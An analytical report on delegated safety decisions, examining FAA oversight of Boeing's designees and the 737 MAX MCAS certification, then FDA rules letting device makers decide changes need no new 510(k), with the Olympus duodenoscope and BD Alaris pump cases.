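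The DOT Office of Inspector General did not test whether unit members' findings were correct or count how many design changes were put in the wrong class. Its results therefore do little to weaken the argument from manufacturers' expertise. They do undermine the claim about attention, because although delegation saved the FAA work, the agency had no reliable way to direct the saved time towards the greatest risks. Taking the work back would not by itself have fixed this, since inspectors might have spent their time on the same paperwork.

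### Supervision since the audit

In its reply, the FAA accepted six of the nine recommendations in full and three in part. It promised risk-based tools and a revised order by March 2017. The order that replaced the annual checklist and two-yearly audit, the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025), did not appear until October 2025.

Under the new system, FAA teams spread their checks over a period of one to four years. The FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025) explains that the length depends on how complex the company's authorisation is and how well the company performs, including its culture. For each delegated function, the FAA sets a minimum number of checks by multiplying severity by likelihood. It measures likelihood by the number of corrective actions the company has yet to complete, giving more weight to systemic problems.

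This should direct more effort to companies with known problems. But a corrective action exists only if someone has already found a fault, so a company that rarely looks for errors, or whose FAA team rarely does, could appear safer than one that looks hard and reports what it finds.

At the end of 2025, the FAA had 72 ODA holders and 1,889 individual designees for aircraft certification, according to its *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*. Its whole safety workforce included 728 engineers and 4,086 inspectors, according to AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers*. Only some of these staff oversee ODAs, since inspectors also cover airlines, repair stations and pilots. The number of engineers is close to what the auditors counted in certification offices in 2015. The FAA plan describes expanding the engineering workforce to strengthen ODA oversight,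 but AVweb reported that the agency lost more engineers than it hired in fiscal year 2025.

The FAA's scorecard for 2024 showed declining performance among ODA holders, more FAA involvement in their projects and higher rates of non-compliance. The FAA thought that switching from a red, yellow and green scale to a five-point scale might explain some of the fall in performance scores. The new scale does not explain the rise in non-compliance, because the FAA had not changed the format for compliance data. Closer FAA involvement might explain that rise, since reviewers who look at more of a company's work usually find more problems.

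## How delegation held up at Boeing

The Boeing 737 MAX is probably the most closely examined case of delegated certification. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, after Boeing employees acting for the agency had made a high proportion of the compliance findings. On 29 October 2018 a MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. In both accidents, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down.

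During development, Boeing and the FAA made several decisions about how new the aircraft and its software were. Each decision affected how much scrutiny followed.

### A derivative of a 1967 design

In 2012 Boeing applied to certify the MAX as a change to the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of that design. It had larger engines than its predecessor, structural changes to accommodate them, new winglets, electronically controlled spoilers and MCAS. FAA staff "had no doubt" that it qualified as a derivative and did not need a new type certificate, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The review team, drawn from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, agreed that the FAA and Boeing had followed the changed product rule.

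But the FAA's guidance on when a change is substantial focuses on large structural alterations. The team noted that it doesn't count new software or a new role for the crew as substantial changes. The FAA also had no criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety standards.

The MAX therefore had to meet a mixture of standards dating from 1967 to 2012. It met only parts of the latest standard on alerting the crew to faults. Another modern standard requires that a trained crew can use the cockpit equipment safely. The aircraft's official data sheet implied that this standard covered the whole aircraft, although Boeing and the FAA had applied it only in part. Boeing did not identify MCAS as having to meet the standard, so nobody assessed whether it did.

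The rule is also limited to a change and the areas it affects, so it leaves out areas that affect the change. The angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them. An engineer could therefore apply the rule correctly without having to examine them. But the sensors did affect MCAS, which could activate wrongly if one of them failed, and both crashes appear to have involved this interaction. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that companies also assess "areas affecting a change".

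### How Boeing presented MCAS

Boeing originally added MCAS because the MAX might not have met the FAA's handling requirements in tight, high-speed turns. The software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to change how heavy the control column felt to the pilot. Pilots normally use the stabiliser to trim the aircraft so they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. The review team considered this a new use of the stabiliser that the regulations had not anticipated.

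The team believed that FAA specialists would probably have required an issue paper if they had fully understood MCAS. In an issue paper, the agency and the company settle how an unusual feature will meet the rules. Working through one would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise the nose.

Investigators differ on why the specialists did not understand MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes a plan by Boeing to downplay the software. The technical review made the milder finding that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but that Boeing's information was fragmented and went to disconnected groups within the agency. The review's evidence cannot settle whether this was deliberate,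 because fragmented information would have left the FAA equally ignorant either way.

Boeing also had to classify how dangerous an MCAS failure would be. It chose "hazardous", which meant showing that the probability of the failure was no more than one in ten million. To reach that figure, Boeing combined the probability that the system would fail with a one-in-a-thousand probability that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions, so the system itself needed a failure probability of only about one in ten thousand. The review team said this was not the industry's standard approach.

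The assessment also relied on pilots. Boeing assumed they would respond correctly to a malfunction within four seconds, taking one second to recognise it and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move just over one degree in that time, which Boeing thought pilots could overcome.

These times came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The team found no studies supporting them and traced the three-second figure to guidance from the 1960s. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

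### A bigger role for MCAS, late in development

During flight testing, Boeing found that the MAX behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. The company extended MCAS to cover those conditions and gave the software much more power to lower the nose. The review's chair, Christopher Hart, said MCAS evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

The FAA had not yet approved the MAX, so the formal test for minor and major changes did not apply to this alteration. The practical question was still whether the existing safety assessment held. The review team found that Boeing had not consistently updated the assessment as MCAS changed and had not identified how the changes might add to the crew's workload.

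Boeing also did not submit certification documents to the FAA describing the software's increased power, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), which covers the first of two MAX reports by the US Transportation Department's inspector general. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they did not, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). Boeing's failure to send the documents does not explain why the FAA staff who knew about the change did not make sure that their colleagues knew too.

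### The pilot-training target

The House committee found that Boeing had made "Level B" training a design objective for the MAX. Pilots who already flew the previous 737 could complete Level B training on a computer, without a flight simulator. That made the aircraft cheaper for airlines to introduce and so easier for Boeing to sell. The objective gave Boeing a commercial reason to treat new functions as minor differences, because the FAA could have required more training if pilots had to learn to counteract one of them.

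During certification, the description of MCAS was removed from the draft operating manual for flight crews. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA board that evaluated the training was not fully aware of the software and could not properly assess what pilots needed to know.

FAA guidance had left a second gap by letting Boeing put most operating procedures in the crew operating manual, which Boeing could change without FAA approval. The regulations require a manufacturer to put operating procedures in the Airplane Flight Manual, which the FAA approves. A change to an emergency procedure could therefore avoid review because of the manual it was in, even if the change was important to safety.

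### What the FAA delegated, and when

The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS for itself. Insurance Journal (2020), citing the inspector general's timeline, reported that the agency delegated final approval to Boeing late in the process and did not review the software in detail until after the Lion Air crash. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87 percent of the certification to Boeing, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

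FAA staff concentrated on features they considered riskier, such as the larger engines and altered landing gear, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. Delegation should work this way, provided that the agency knows which features are risky. But the FAA judged the risk of MCAS from an incomplete account of the software.

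The FAA office that oversaw Boeing also had only 25 engineers and technical project managers for about 1,500 Boeing engineers who acted for the agency, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021). The technical review found that some of the office's engineers had limited knowledge of key technical aspects of the MAX. In the team's view, extensive delegation does not compromise safety by itself if the regulator stays engaged, but on MCAS the FAA could not independently judge what Boeing proposed.

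### Delegation, disclosure and guidance

In its second report, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that FAA guidance did not adequately cover adding new technology to existing models. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

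Delegation alone therefore does not explain the crashes. The table lists each of the main failures, with an estimate of whether the FAA would have avoided it by doing the work itself.

| Failure | Source of the problem | Would FAA staff have avoided it by doing the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on derivatives overlooked software and the crew's role | FAA guidance | No, they would have used the same guidance |
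| Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds | FAA guidance, and Boeing's use of it | Probably not |
| Boeing did not send the FAA documents on the more powerful MCAS | Disclosure by Boeing | Only if they had asked for them or learned of the change in testing |
| FAA flight-test staff knew of the change but key colleagues did not | Communication within the FAA | No |
| The FAA gave Boeing final approval of software it did not fully understand | Delegation | Quite possibly, since approving it would have required a closer look |
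| Boeing engineers sometimes approved designs they had worked on | Delegation | Yes |

The last row comes from the second report. World of Aviation reported that interviews confirmed the same engineer had sometimes worked on a design and then approved it as a unit member. The inspector general thought this might not provide enough independence.

Politicians drew opposite conclusions from the finding that Boeing followed the process. In *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (Air Freight News, 2020), two leading House Republicans said that the FAA had followed its process and that it and Boeing now had to re-evaluate the assumptions behind their decisions. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" and an FAA captured by the company it regulated. They argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft within five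 months were clear evidence of a broken system.

The Democrats' argument is stronger on this point, because if two parties can follow a process without noticing a fatal flaw, the process needs more than better assumptions. But following a process doesn't guarantee that a plane meets every standard, and the technical review asked the FAA to re-examine whether the MAX complied with three of them, including the one on demonstrating stalls.

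Boeing (2021) responded to the second report by saying it had made "significant changes to reinforce our safety practices". The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. The inspector general's office lists two as still open, including one to update the changed product rule to deal with new technology and exceptions.

### Pressure on the people who sign

The evidence that Boeing put undue pressure on unit members is stronger for its factories than for the certification of the MAX. The technical review reported signs of pressure on engineers certifying the MAX for the FAA, but gave no details. The inspector general found evidence of undue pressure at Boeing during the same years, though none of the problems related directly to the MAX, according to Insurance Journal.

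Concern about pressure predated the FAA's certification of the aircraft. The House committee's report covers a 2016 survey on the subject. Boeing and the FAA identified concerns at several Boeing sites, and the agency issued a formal compliance action in November 2018, according to a passage from the inspector general's first report that appears in FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*. Boeing was still working on its response in mid-2020.

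In August 2020 the FAA proposed penalties totaling $1.25 million over events at the South Carolina plant where Boeing builds the 787. *FAA Says Boeing Pressured Agency Designees* (Werfelman, 2020) reports that the larger penalty, $1.07 million, covered two allegations. The FAA alleged that employees in two ODA units reported to managers outside the approved ODA structure from November 2017 to July 2019, and that Boeing pressured or interfered with unit members between September 2018 and May 2019. The other penalty, $184,522, concerned a single aircraft inspection in February 2020, nearly a year after the second MAX crash.

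The FAA also said that the unit had inspected the aircraft properly despite the pressure. This suggests that the unit members resisted, but a system that depends on employees resisting their employer is fragile. Boeing settled the two cases for $1.21 million, according to Fierce Electronics. The MAX crashes and grounding cost the company more than $20 billion, so the fear of another disaster should deter Boeing far more than the fear of a fine. But a manager under schedule pressure may not believe that a particular shortcut will cause a disaster.

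Seven named whistleblowers from Boeing, the FAA and the engine maker GE Aviation gave accounts to the Senate Commerce Committee. Curtis Ewbank, a former Boeing engineer, said the company's "slice and dice" approach to certifying the MAX kept MCAS from getting proper scrutiny. Richard Kucera, a former GE engineer, said he had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing them to pass the same tests. The committee's Democratic staff also reported "relentless" schedule pressure on MAX production workers. People who come forward are not a representative sample, but Kucera's account suggests that the conflict of duties also existed outside Boeing.

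After a separate 20-month investigation, Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA ran these tests while recertifying the MAX, since pilots' reaction time was among the assumptions that had proved wrong after the original certification.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general returned to the subject in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), which criticised how the FAA handled allegations of undue pressure. Boeing had reported 34 such allegations to the FAA. The agency had not made Boeing supply enough detail about them, and changes to its own review process had delayed their resolution.

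The 34 cases are unproven allegations. Their number can't show whether pressure was getting worse, because a company that encourages employees to speak up will receive more complaints. The FAA's slow response matters more, since an employee who sees nothing come of a complaint has less reason to make another.

### What Congress changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020. It required the FAA to approve unit members and give them FAA advisers, and it limited delegation. It also extended federal whistleblower protection to the employees, contractors and suppliers of aircraft manufacturers, allowed larger penalties for undue pressure, and ordered a review of whether the FAA had enough technical staff.

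These measures address both delegation and disclosure. If a system grows more powerful late in development, for example, an engineer with an FAA adviser has someone to tell. But none of the measures has the FAA decide whether a design change is minor or major.

The FAA was slow to carry out parts of the law. It missed the September 2021 deadline for the staffing review. Congress had also given it 30 days to start work on a rule requiring manufacturers to have a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards. The agency published a proposal in January 2023 and a final rule in April 2024. Existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply. In a 2015 settlement with the FAA, Boeing had promised to adopt such a system, and the agency accepted the one at Boeing's airliner division in 2020.

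### The expert panel

The Act also required a panel of independent experts to review companies that hold an ODA for designing and building large airliners, which in practice meant Boeing. The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024. It examined more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven staff surveys by the company and two unions, and held more than 250 interviews. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

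By then Boeing had moved its engineers out of the business units' chain of command, so that they reported to the chief engineer. It had also separated the administration of its ODA from the design engineers and business units in 2021, and in 2022 it had appointed an ombudsperson whom unit members could approach with concerns.

The panel agreed that this restructuring had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide whom it furloughs first. This form of pressure is hard to prove because an employer can apply it without mentioning a particular finding. Unit members also doubted whether Boeing's systems for reporting safety concerns would protect them from retaliation.

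Boeing had changed how it talked about safety more than it had changed managers' incentives. The panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4 percent of executives' annual bonuses for 2022. The bonus formula therefore rewarded them little for safety directly, though their full financial interest in it was larger than this figure suggests, because bonuses are only part of what executives earn and a safety disaster would also hurt the share price.

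Boeing's lawyers had briefed some of the employees before the panel interviewed them, and confidentiality agreements kept the company's proprietary information out of the published report. Both would tend to make the report less critical.

The panel addressed 44 of its 53 recommendations to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. In September 2024 the FAA agreed with all of them and said it was tracking their completion (FAA, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, 2024).

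### Losing and regaining the power to issue airworthiness certificates

Boeing has since regained one delegated power that it lost after the crashes, the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. This power applies to finished aircraft, not to design changes, and MCAS was part of the approved design. The return of this power is therefore evidence about Boeing's factories, but almost none about how well the company classifies changes.

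The FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates from Boeing for the 737 MAX in November 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in February 2022, because of production problems. Both decisions came years before a panel blew out of a new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, although Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) links Boeing's loss of authority to that accident.

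In August 2023, FAA officials asked their superiors to let Boeing resume issuing the certificates, but the accident interrupted that effort. According to the Department of Transportation OIG, these officials did not know that the agency was still investigating allegations of undue pressure. The OIG also found that the FAA had no criteria for deciding when to return the authority.

They also doubted the inspection data, partly because of how FAA inspectors classify faults. Inspectors must label each production fault they find as isolated or systemic, and may not require Boeing to look for the root cause of an isolated one. Of 107 faults in inspection and testing at the 737 factory over three years, inspectors labelled only three as systemic. They even labelled faulty work instructions as isolated, although Boeing used the same instructions on every aircraft.

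In September 2025 the FAA returned part of Boeing's authority to issue certificates, and the two began issuing them in alternate weeks. Boeing regained full authority on 20 July 2026, according to *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026). The FAA's main reason was that, over eight months, it had seen "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates. It also said the change would let inspectors look for risks earlier in production, and that it would continue its audits.

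Alternating weeks was a sensible test because the FAA and Boeing's unit inspected aircraft from the same factories. But Boeing's unit knew that the FAA was comparing results, and may have been more careful than it will be in a normal year. Similar findings also do not show that either side caught every serious fault.

The most detailed objections predate the decision. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed out in a letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025) that FAA officials had asked to return the authority to Boeing in 2023, while the agency's data showed production quality declining. She also noted that in 2022 the FAA had renewed Boeing's whole ODA for three years instead of the usual five, so that it could check improvements in areas such as interference and independence. She asked the agency whether Boeing had made those improvements and what criteria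 it would have to meet before getting more authority back.

The FAA had promised the inspector general that it would set specific, measurable criteria by the end of September 2025, the month the partial return began. In July 2026, it gave consistent quality and comparable findings as its reasons. Neither sets a limit on faults or a condition for taking the power away again.

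## Deciding that a changed medical device needs no new FDA clearance

A company that changes a medical device often doesn't have to justify the change to anyone outside the company. If its staff decide that the change needs no new 510(k), they only have to document the decision in a letter to file, which stays in the company's records. Boeing, by contrast, had to present its case for the 737 MAX to the FAA before any airline could fly the aircraft, even if it left things out.

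### The test in the regulations

The FDA clears a device through a 510(k) by finding it "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. Federal regulations (21 CFR 807.81(a)(3)) require a new 510(k) before a company makes a major change in the device's intended use or a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, such as a significant change in design, material, chemical composition, energy source or manufacturing process.

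The FDA tells manufacturers to assess the risks of a change before testing the altered device. If the assessment shows that the change could have a significant effect, the company must submit a 510(k), even if routine testing then finds nothing unexpected. If the assessment shows no such effect, the company repeats the relevant tests from the original design and reconsiders whether a 510(k) is needed if a result is unexpected.

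Adding a safeguard doesn't remove the need for a new 510(k) either. In one of the FDA's examples, customers complain that a device heats fluid too slowly, so the manufacturer fits a more powerful heater. The fluid can now cause a worse burn, and the manufacturer raises its rating of the risk from "tolerable but undesirable" to "unacceptable". The change needs a new 510(k) even if the manufacturer adds a control that brings the risk back down. Otherwise companies could avoid review by adding safeguards that nobody outside the company had examined.

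Changes in intended use usually show up in the labelling. A company generally needs a new 510(k) to relabel a single-use device as reusable, or to sell a prescription device over the counter. It generally doesn't need one for the reverse, which narrows a use the FDA has already considered. But a design change can alter how people use a device without changing the label. If a manufacturer makes an adult urinary catheter so narrow that it works only in children, it needs a new 510(k) even if the label never mentions children.

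### Removing the coating from a guidewire

The FDA's general guidance includes a model letter to file for an invented product, a cannula that connects a patient's blood vessels to a heart-lung machine and comes with a steel guidewire. The supplier has stopped making the coated version of the wire, so the manufacturer wants to use the same wire without the coating.

The manufacturer starts with the purpose of the change. A change meant to make the device significantly safer or more effective would need a 510(k) without further analysis, but here the manufacturer is only reacting to its supplier. The design and material both change while the label stays the same, so the manufacturer works through one flowchart for the design and another for the material.

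On the design flowchart, the company first rules out a change to the control mechanism, operating principle, energy source, sterilisation or packaging. It then considers the wire, which is slightly thinner without the coating. It decides that this won't affect how surgeons use the wire or make it weaker, because the coating added no strength. It rates a change in how the wire interacts with the other parts as "unlikely, but possible". To support its decision, it cites earlier cannulas of its own that the FDA cleared with bare steel wires and that performed much the same. The company needs no clinical data, and when it tests the parts together, it finds nothing unexpected.

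The main concern on the materials flowchart is that more bare steel will touch the patient's blood. But the tips of the old wire were already bare, and the company had tested them for the last clearance. The company also confirms that the steel comes from the same supplier, that earlier wires have not rusted and that no manufacturing residue remains on the surface. Both flowcharts end in documentation, so the company writes a letter to file.

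An FDA investigator should be able to follow the argument from the letter and the documents it refers to. The agency asks for:

- a description of the device, the change and the reason for it
- the number of the last clearance and a comparison with the device as last cleared
- the relevant questions from the guidance, answered with reasons
- references to the supporting risk analyses and tests
- the conclusion, a date and a signature.

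The company should explain its answers to the flowchart's questions, not just tick yes or no. For a trivial change, such as putting a new owner's logo on the label, a short explanation is enough. The company should also have a way to reopen the decision if one of its assumptions turns out to be wrong. The FDA lets the company choose who reviews and approves the decision.

The model letter includes a fact that counts against its conclusion: the coating made the wire more slippery. An investigator who gave this fact more weight than the company did could challenge the decision. Omitting it would have made the letter look more convincing but less useful to anyone reviewing the decision.

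### Adding an alarm to an infusion pump

The FDA has separate guidance for software changes, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), but the legal test is the same. The FDA counts any software modification as a design change, even if the company calls it a patch or a tweak.

One of its examples is an infusion pump, which delivers drugs or fluids into a patient at a set rate. The pump sounds one alarm for any blockage in the line. The manufacturer wants to replace this with two alarms, one for blockages upstream of the pump and one for blockages downstream, so that staff know where to look.

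The manufacturer first asks whether the change only strengthens cybersecurity, and then whether it only returns the software to the specification of the last cleared version. If either answer were yes, the manufacturer would usually write a letter to file. Here both answers are no, because the cleared pump had one alarm by design. The manufacturer next asks whether the change creates or alters a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, and whether it adds or alters a safeguard against such harm. The alarm is a safeguard, and a patient could be seriously hurt if staff did not clear a blockage correctly, so the change needs a new 510(k) even though it is an improvement. If the answers to both of these questions had been no, the manufacturer would then have asked whether the change could significantly affect the pump's clinical performance.

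A company can sometimes alter a safeguard without triggering this part of the test. Two other examples concern a surgical robot that stops moving if its position sensor readings differ by more than a set amount. The robot stops so often that it distracts the surgeon. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) if it lets the instrument tip move further before the robot stops, even though it has analyzed the wider limit and found it safe. If it keeps the limit and calculates the movement more accurately, it can move on to the question about clinical performance.

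If a manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of harm, the FDA tells it to judge the risk by severity alone. This rule is stricter for software than for hardware, because engineers can often estimate how frequently a physical part will break, but they cannot use conventional statistics to predict how frequently a programming error will cause a failure.

Software changes that users never notice are often the hardest to classify. A company might move its code to another programming language or reorganise it to make it easier to maintain, which can accidentally change what the device does. The FDA says that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a new 510(k) even if the performance claims and risks stay the same. It encourages companies to ask it about such cases, which it calls "gray areas".

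### How small changes add up

The baseline for each new version is the device as the FDA last cleared it. In *Letter-to-File*, regulatory consultant Sarah Pleaugh describes using the wrong baseline as a common mistake. In her example, the FDA cleared a spinal implant that began to give way under a load of 150 newtons, partly by comparing it with a predicate that gave way at 130. The company later adds a manufacturing step, and the implant now gives way at 130 newtons. Although the altered implant is as strong as the predicate, the company must compare it with the stronger, 150-newton version that the FDA cleared.

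The same loss could happen gradually, since four separate changes that each reduce the implant's strength by 5 newtons would leave it 20 newtons weaker than the cleared device. When a company makes several changes at once, the FDA also requires it to assess them separately and together. If only one change needs a 510(k), the company can introduce the others immediately, provided they don't depend on that one.

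Adding up old changes is difficult if the company documented them badly. Pleaugh describes a device cleared in 2002 and changed five times since, with a letter to file for each change. When the company plans a sixth change in 2018, it has to consider all six together. It may then conclude that it should have submitted one of the earlier changes, or the combination, to the FDA years ago. New managers and regulatory staff may also read the guidance differently from their predecessors.

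A company in this position may have to stop shipments while it investigates, return to the original design, or submit what Pleaugh calls a "catch-up" 510(k). She advises companies to be open with the FDA. But a company that submits a catch-up 510(k) tells the agency that it may have been selling an uncleared device, so it has a reason not to review its old letters too closely.

Once the FDA clears the altered device, that version becomes the new baseline. The submission should describe earlier unfiled changes, but only at the level of detail used in the first 510(k). For example, the company would have to mention a reworded warning but not a different resistor on a circuit board. Some changes can therefore become part of the baseline without a reviewer ever seeing them.

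### When the FDA sees the letter

The company does not send the letter to the FDA. The FDA's *510(k) Device Modifications* (2013), a notice for a public meeting, explained that the agency typically reviews these decisions only if it looks for them during an inspection or if the company describes the changes in a later 510(k). Inspections do not necessarily focus on the information needed to judge a design change, and inspectors read only a sample of a company's files.

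If a company wrongly believes none of its changes needs a 510(k), it won't file a later submission that mentions them. An inspector may then be the only outsider who could find the error before the device causes trouble.

### The dispute over the threshold, 1997 to 2017

The FDA published the original guidance in January 1997, after two drafts. Its earlier attempts to set out general principles had been only partly successful, and a list matching every type of device with every possible change would have filled volumes, so the agency chose flowcharts as a compromise. When a 1997 flowchart ended in "new 510(k)", the FDA told manufacturers to "strongly consider" submitting one. In the 2017 guidance, the same result means that a submission is "likely required".

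In 2009 the FDA set up a working group on the 510(k) process, after criticism of how it had cleared a knee implant called Menaflex. In August 2010 the group recommended that the agency clarify which changes need a new 510(k), and explore requiring manufacturers to send it periodic lists of the changes they had made without one.

The law firm Morgan Lewis summarised the group's reasons in *FDA Issues Recommendations on 510(k) Reform and Use of Science* (2010). When a company submitted a 510(k) for one change, reviewers sometimes could not evaluate the device properly because the company had already made so many unreported changes. Manufacturers also often thought they needed a new 510(k) only if a change could make the device worse.

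In FDA Law Blog's *CDRH Releases Preliminary Reports with Recommendations for 510(k) Program*, industry lawyers objected that periodic lists would probably add to companies' burden "without much improvement in patient safety". The consumer group Public Citizen welcomed the FDA's wider plans in its *Comments on FDA 510(k) Medical Devices Working Group Preliminary Report and Recommendations*, arguing that the existing process had failed to keep dangerous devices off the market.

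The lawyers' claim about safety was difficult to test because nobody knew how often companies under-classified changes, and the lists were a way to find out. Their claim about the burden was weaker. Companies already had to document every change, so listing the changes would have cost much less than preparing a 510(k) for each. However, the lists would have protected people only if the FDA had staff to read them.

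In July 2011 the FDA issued a draft to replace the 1997 guidance. Gaffney's *In Major Victory for Industry, FDA says Existing 510(k) Guidance to Remain* (2014) cites Jennifer Newberger of FDA Law Blog, who wrote that many changes that companies would have handled with a letter to file would now need a 510(k), and that none would move from a 510(k) to a letter to file. Critics warned that the extra submissions would create a backlog and slow reviews. Industry claimed that submissions would rise exponentially, according to the law firm Sidley's *US FDA Issues Final Guidance on Changes Related to Cleared* (2017).

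Congress sided with industry in July 2012, ordering the FDA to withdraw the draft, keeping the 1997 guidance in force and giving the agency 18 months to report on its policy. At an FDA public meeting in June 2013, industry representatives said the existing policy worked well without major changes. They wanted the FDA to put more emphasis on companies' own design controls and risk management, according to Citeline's *Industry Says Update To 510(k) Modification Policy Should Emphasize Design Controls*.

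The FDA had already expressed doubts about relying on risk management. Under the main international standard, each manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, often with little objective data on how likely a harm is, so two companies could follow the standard correctly and still classify similar changes differently. The agency also asked again about periodic reports, which it compared to the annual reports that makers of approved class III devices, the highest-risk class, already submitted. It suggested it might accept reports in place of some 510(k)s for lower-risk devices.

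In its 2014 report to Congress, the FDA concluded that the 1997 guidance was "a solid foundation and should remain mostly unchanged". Gaffney reported that patient and consumer groups had generally supported stricter rules. The agency published new draft guidances in 2016 and the final versions in October 2017, saying it did not intend to change its policy significantly. Manufacturers' risk assessments are central to both guidances, despite the FDA's earlier doubts, and neither requires periodic reports.

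Industry's argument about the threshold was reasonable, because thousands of submissions for harmless changes would have taken reviewers away from riskier devices. But it didn't justify rejecting periodic reports, which would have let the FDA check how companies applied the existing threshold.

### Olympus and the duodenoscope

In 2010, Olympus began selling a new duodenoscope in the United States, the TJF-Q180V. Doctors pass a duodenoscope down a patient's throat to treat blocked bile and pancreatic ducts. US hospitals used these scopes in more than 500,000 procedures a year, cleaning them between uses. A small lever at the tip, moved by a wire, steers the doctor's instruments. In earlier Olympus models, the wire ran through an open channel that staff had to flush clean. Olympus sealed the channel on the new model to keep fluid out.

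Olympus classified the change itself and decided it did not need a new 510(k). The FDA did not notice until late 2013 or early 2014, about three years after sales began. In autumn 2013, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had alerted the agency to a possible link between duodenoscopes and drug-resistant infections. The FDA asked Olympus for a 510(k) but left the scope on the market, because Olympus supplied about 85 percent of US gastrointestinal endoscopes and hospitals could not easily have replaced them. The FDA cleared a redesigned version in January 2016, and Olympus recalled the existing scopes to modify them.

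That month, Democratic staff on the Senate health committee published an investigation led by Senator Patty Murray. They counted at least 25 outbreaks between 2012 and early 2015 linked to several manufacturers' sealed-channel duodenoscopes, affecting at least 250 patients worldwide. Murray also introduced a bill pressing the FDA to clarify its policy on device changes, according to Informa Pharma Intelligence's *510(k) Modifications Guidance Docs Finalized At Long Last*.

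Patients caught these infections because bacteria survived in scopes that hospitals had cleaned. The tip had crevices that staff struggled to clean, and fluid could leak past the seal into a channel they could no longer flush. The missing 510(k) did not cause either problem, but it meant that FDA reviewers had no opportunity to ask Olympus for evidence that hospitals could clean the new design.

It is less clear that a review would have prevented the outbreaks. Investigators also linked infections to duodenoscopes made by Pentax and Fujifilm. In 2019, after the FDA had cleared the redesigned Olympus scope, studies the agency had ordered from manufacturers found bacteria of high concern in up to 5.4 percent of properly collected samples from cleaned scopes. An earlier review might have reduced the danger but probably would not have eliminated it.

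The FDA could have learned about the new scope from a periodic report by 2011 or 2012, if Olympus had listed the change and someone at the agency had read the list. The FDA could then have asked for a 510(k) before most of the outbreaks.

In December 2018, Olympus's subsidiary Olympus Medical Systems pleaded guilty in a case about its failure to file required reports on infections in 2012 and 2013. The company agreed to pay $85 million in fines and forfeiture. The charges did not concern the missing 510(k).

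### Becton Dickinson and the Alaris pump

Olympus misclassified a single redesign, whereas the Alaris infusion pump came to differ from its cleared versions through several years of changes. Becton Dickinson (BD) acquired the pump in 2015 when it bought the device maker CareFusion. As with any 510(k) device, the manufacturer decided which changes to submit. The FDA had more legal control over this manufacturer than over most because its infusion pump business had been under a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement, since 2007. Even so, the pump stayed on sale with changes that the agency had not cleared.

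The problem became public in February 2020, when BD announced a recall of about 774,000 devices because of software errors, alarm problems and other faults. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class and said it had received reports of 55 injuries and one death. BD also stopped most shipments and told investors that it would need a comprehensive new 510(k). Its shares fell by about 12 percent in a day.

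BD submitted the 510(k) in April 2021, and the FDA cleared the updated pump in July 2023, almost three and a half years after the announcement. Until then, BD could generally supply the pump only to customers with a medical need for it. The FDA had allowed Olympus to keep selling its scope for a similar reason. If hospitals depend on a device, the FDA cannot remove it without putting other patients at risk, so a company that under-classifies changes to a popular device may face less pressure than one would expect from the law.

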